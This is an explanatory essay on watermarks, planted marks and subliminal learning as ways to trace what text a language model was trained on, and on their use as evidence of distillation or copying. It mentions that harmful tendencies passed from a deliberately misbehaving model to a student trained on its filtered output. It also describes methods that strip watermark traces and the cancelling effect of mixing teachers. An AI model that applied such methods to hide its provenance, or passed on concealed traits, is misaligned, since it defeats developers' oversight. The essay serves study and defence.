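Further training on clean text, the obvious way to remove a trace, only weakened it in the 2024 experiments. After a second round of fine-tuning on human writing, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence of the trace.

Deliberate removal works better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested several methods, some applied to the training text and one to the finished student model. Two of them reduced the watermark's trace to the level of an unmarked model, one with little or no loss of the skills the student had learned from its teacher. Ordinary paraphrasing of the training data was less reliable and often made the student worse.

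They also found that a developer may not need to remove the watermarks. When a student model learned from several teachers with different keys, the watermarks partly cancelled each other out, and detection became harder as the number of teachers grew. The student performed about as well as before. A company accused of copying from four American developers would have such a mixture of teachers.

Meta's researchers have since reported a much stronger trace in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They applied a new watermark to a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to mathematics problems, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student model on 2,352 of the correct solutions. The student's score on a school mathematics test rose from 64.5 to 79.9 percent. The watermark's trace in the student had a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, partly because the scoring rule gives more weight to positions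 where the model had a real choice of words. Students trained on text with either of two older watermarks, one of them SynthID-Text, also showed clear traces.

Pan's team, by contrast, found no trace of SynthID-Text in a student's output when the watermark took two or more preceding words into account. Both results can be right, because the teams had different access. The Meta researchers had the student's weights and its exact training text, all of it watermarked, and examined the student's predictions on that text. Pan's team examined what the student wrote in response to unrelated prompts. Together, the results suggest that a watermark based on several preceding words leaves a trace that only a tester with access like the Meta researchers' can find.

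A provider that suspects distillation may be well placed to test for it, because its logs contain the answers it sent to any accounts it has identified, and several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. But Claude's watermark dates only from August 2026, so answers collected from Claude in 2024 or 2025 can't have left a watermark trace, though answers from Gemini in those years could have.

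### Marks planted by data owners

No generating model can watermark human-written data as it is produced, but the data's owner can plant a mark in it and look for that mark in a finished model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, the 2023 paper that also discussed how to detect hidden training data, proposed this for a public data trust, a national body that would collect web data, license it to AI companies and spend part of the proceeds on the people whose work the data contained. Before handing over a dataset, the trust would add material that taught any model trained on the dataset to give a secret answer to a secret question.

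The paper calls these pairs "digital signatures", although they are unrelated to the signatures on a file. The developer must not be able to find them, a model should learn them in a single pass, other models should almost never give the answers, and the additions must not make the model worse. The paper says it is unclear whether any method meets all four requirements. Finding the mark would also show that a developer had used the trust's data, but not that it had used only that data. Some training methods also weaken planted marks, though they slightly reduce the model's performance.

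*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a working version. In its experiments, neither the secret question nor the secret answer appeared in the training data, so a developer could not remove the mark by searching for them or by blocking the model from reciting its training text. The models had up to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch, with planted text making up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. The test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, and the models did as well on standard benchmarks as unmarked ones.

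The tester only needs to see the model's 20 most likely next tokens, which some commercial services reveal. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token had about a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the top 20. Three secret tokens in a row would all appear by chance about once in 15 billion attempts. But the data's owner must know the developer's tokeniser and model architecture before publishing the data, and commercial developers may not disclose either.

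The required share of planted text may also be a problem. If a 36-trillion-token corpus like Qwen3's needed the same 0.005 percent, the owner would have to plant 1.8 billion tokens, far more than one newspaper could slip into its archive. But earlier poisoning research, in which 250 documents were enough, suggests that the number of planted texts may matter more than their share. The planted texts were also repeated throughout the training data, and ordinary deduplication would probably remove most of the copies.

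Paraphrasing removes planted marks more often than it removes the facts around them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tests several kinds of mark, including unusual phrases, patterns in program code and invented links between topics. After a model paraphrased all the data, 31 percent of the marks survived, mostly because a link between two topics doesn't depend on the wording. The AUC of the test for marks fell from 0.902 to 0.864. AUC is the probability that the test scores a case with the mark higher than one without it, so after paraphrasing the test would rank about one pair in seven wrongly. That may justify asking a developer for its records, but it is far too weak to prove copying.

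### Traits that pass through filtered text

A model's output can also carry traits that nobody deliberately put there. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, summarised by Gisler and colleagues, a model that had been told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the rest. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed from a model trained to misbehave to one trained on its output. This effect is called subliminal learning.

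Because numbers are unusual training data, Gisler and colleagues ran a test with paraphrases of ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and trained another copy on 10,000 of the results. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. The gains for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the result for owls could have been due to chance.

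The dolphin-loving model then paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. A check found softened insults in under half a percent of the paraphrases, yet the student trained on these paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 18 points. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle differences in meaning may remain, but they are unlikely to explain so large a rise.

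*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, even while it writes numbers, and this slightly changes which numbers it picks. A second copy can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, which then makes it favour cats when asked about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The same direction would mean something else in a different model, which would explain why the effect mostly stays within one model.

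The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained small corrections to the model's weights, a method called LoRA, and only at some sizes of correction. It disappeared when they trained all of the weights directly. It also depended on the instruction that opens each conversation. One student model named the wolf in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50 percent of answers with the opening instruction used in training, and in 13 percent without it.

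Tang, Anand and Paulo dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026). They found transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when all of its weights were trained, and much weaker transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the two models had different starting values and had read their training data in a different order, only 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points between two different architectures. A few pairs of different models showed large gains, so a developer can't rule out transfer just because the teacher is someone else's model.

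The same paper shows why filters miss the signal. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. Between 40 and 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of small models, and between 5 and 36 percent in another. A filter that reads documents one at a time can't detect a pattern that exists only in the dataset's totals.

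### Why the record should name the generating model

In Gisler's experiment, the paraphrases from the dolphin-loving model and the neutral one came from the same software, with the same paraphrasing instruction, and passed the same filters. Only one line of the teacher's opening instructions differed. A record with only the words "paraphrased by GPT-4.1 nano" would have been true of both datasets, so the record needs to include the instructions too. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) supports this with experiments on AI agents, in which both the generating model and its prompts affected the traits the student acquired.

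With that information, a developer can examine the generating model instead of its text. Gisler and colleagues suggest this as a possible safeguard where content filters fail. For example, a teacher model's preference for dolphins can't be seen in its paraphrases about software updates, but it is obvious when someone asks the model about animals. If the developer discovers in September that a model it used in May had a dangerous behavior, it can find and remove everything that model generated, including the passages that look harmless.

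The risk is probably greatest in a developer's own pipeline, where a model often rewrites text used to train a copy or close relative of itself. The developer can also most easily keep an accurate record there, because it chose the model and wrote the instructions. For rewritten text from the web, a watermark might identify the company whose model generated the wording, but it wouldn't reveal the instructions the model was given.

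These experiments used small models and mostly trivial preferences, and nobody has shown that an ordinary web corpus passes on a harmful trait in this way. But a record of the model and its instructions takes only a few hundred bytes, and the developer can't reconstruct it later from the text.

### A trace and a signature as evidence

A signature helps only if everyone who handles the text keeps the signature intact. The trace that text leaves in a model trained on it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation and can survive after someone has deleted every file and label, so it is more useful against a company that denies having used the data.

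A valid signature identifies one key and one document, and anyone with the public key can check it. A watermark trace is much less precise. It indicates that a model has learned from a substantial amount of text with a certain pattern, but doesn't identify the documents or show how the developer obtained them. The developer might have bought the text through false accounts, or collected it from public web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers. Or the developer might have trained on the output of another student model that had inherited the pattern. *DITTO* (2025) shows that someone can use a student model that has inherited a watermark to imitate that watermark, whereas copying a signed document doesn't reveal the private key.

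Checking a trace also requires the secret watermark key. If the accuser publishes the key, anyone can use it to remove the mark, but if the accuser keeps it secret, outsiders have to take the result on trust. An independent laboratory could run the test confidentially, but it would need to know that the accuser had chosen the key in advance. Someone who tries a million random keys on a model that was not trained on the watermarked text should expect one to give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, so a result of 10⁻⁵ is weak evidence if the accuser could have searched for it.

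Ordinary cryptography can solve that problem. The provider can publish a timestamped commitment to the key before the suspect model exists, and a data owner can do the same for a planted question and answer. Later, the laboratory checks that the revealed key matches the commitment and runs a single test.

In a distillation case, the provider would also need timestamped logs of the answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. The laboratory could then test the suspect model on those answers and on similar marked answers sent to other customers. If the trace were much stronger for the answers sent to the suspicious accounts, web scraping would be a less convincing explanation.
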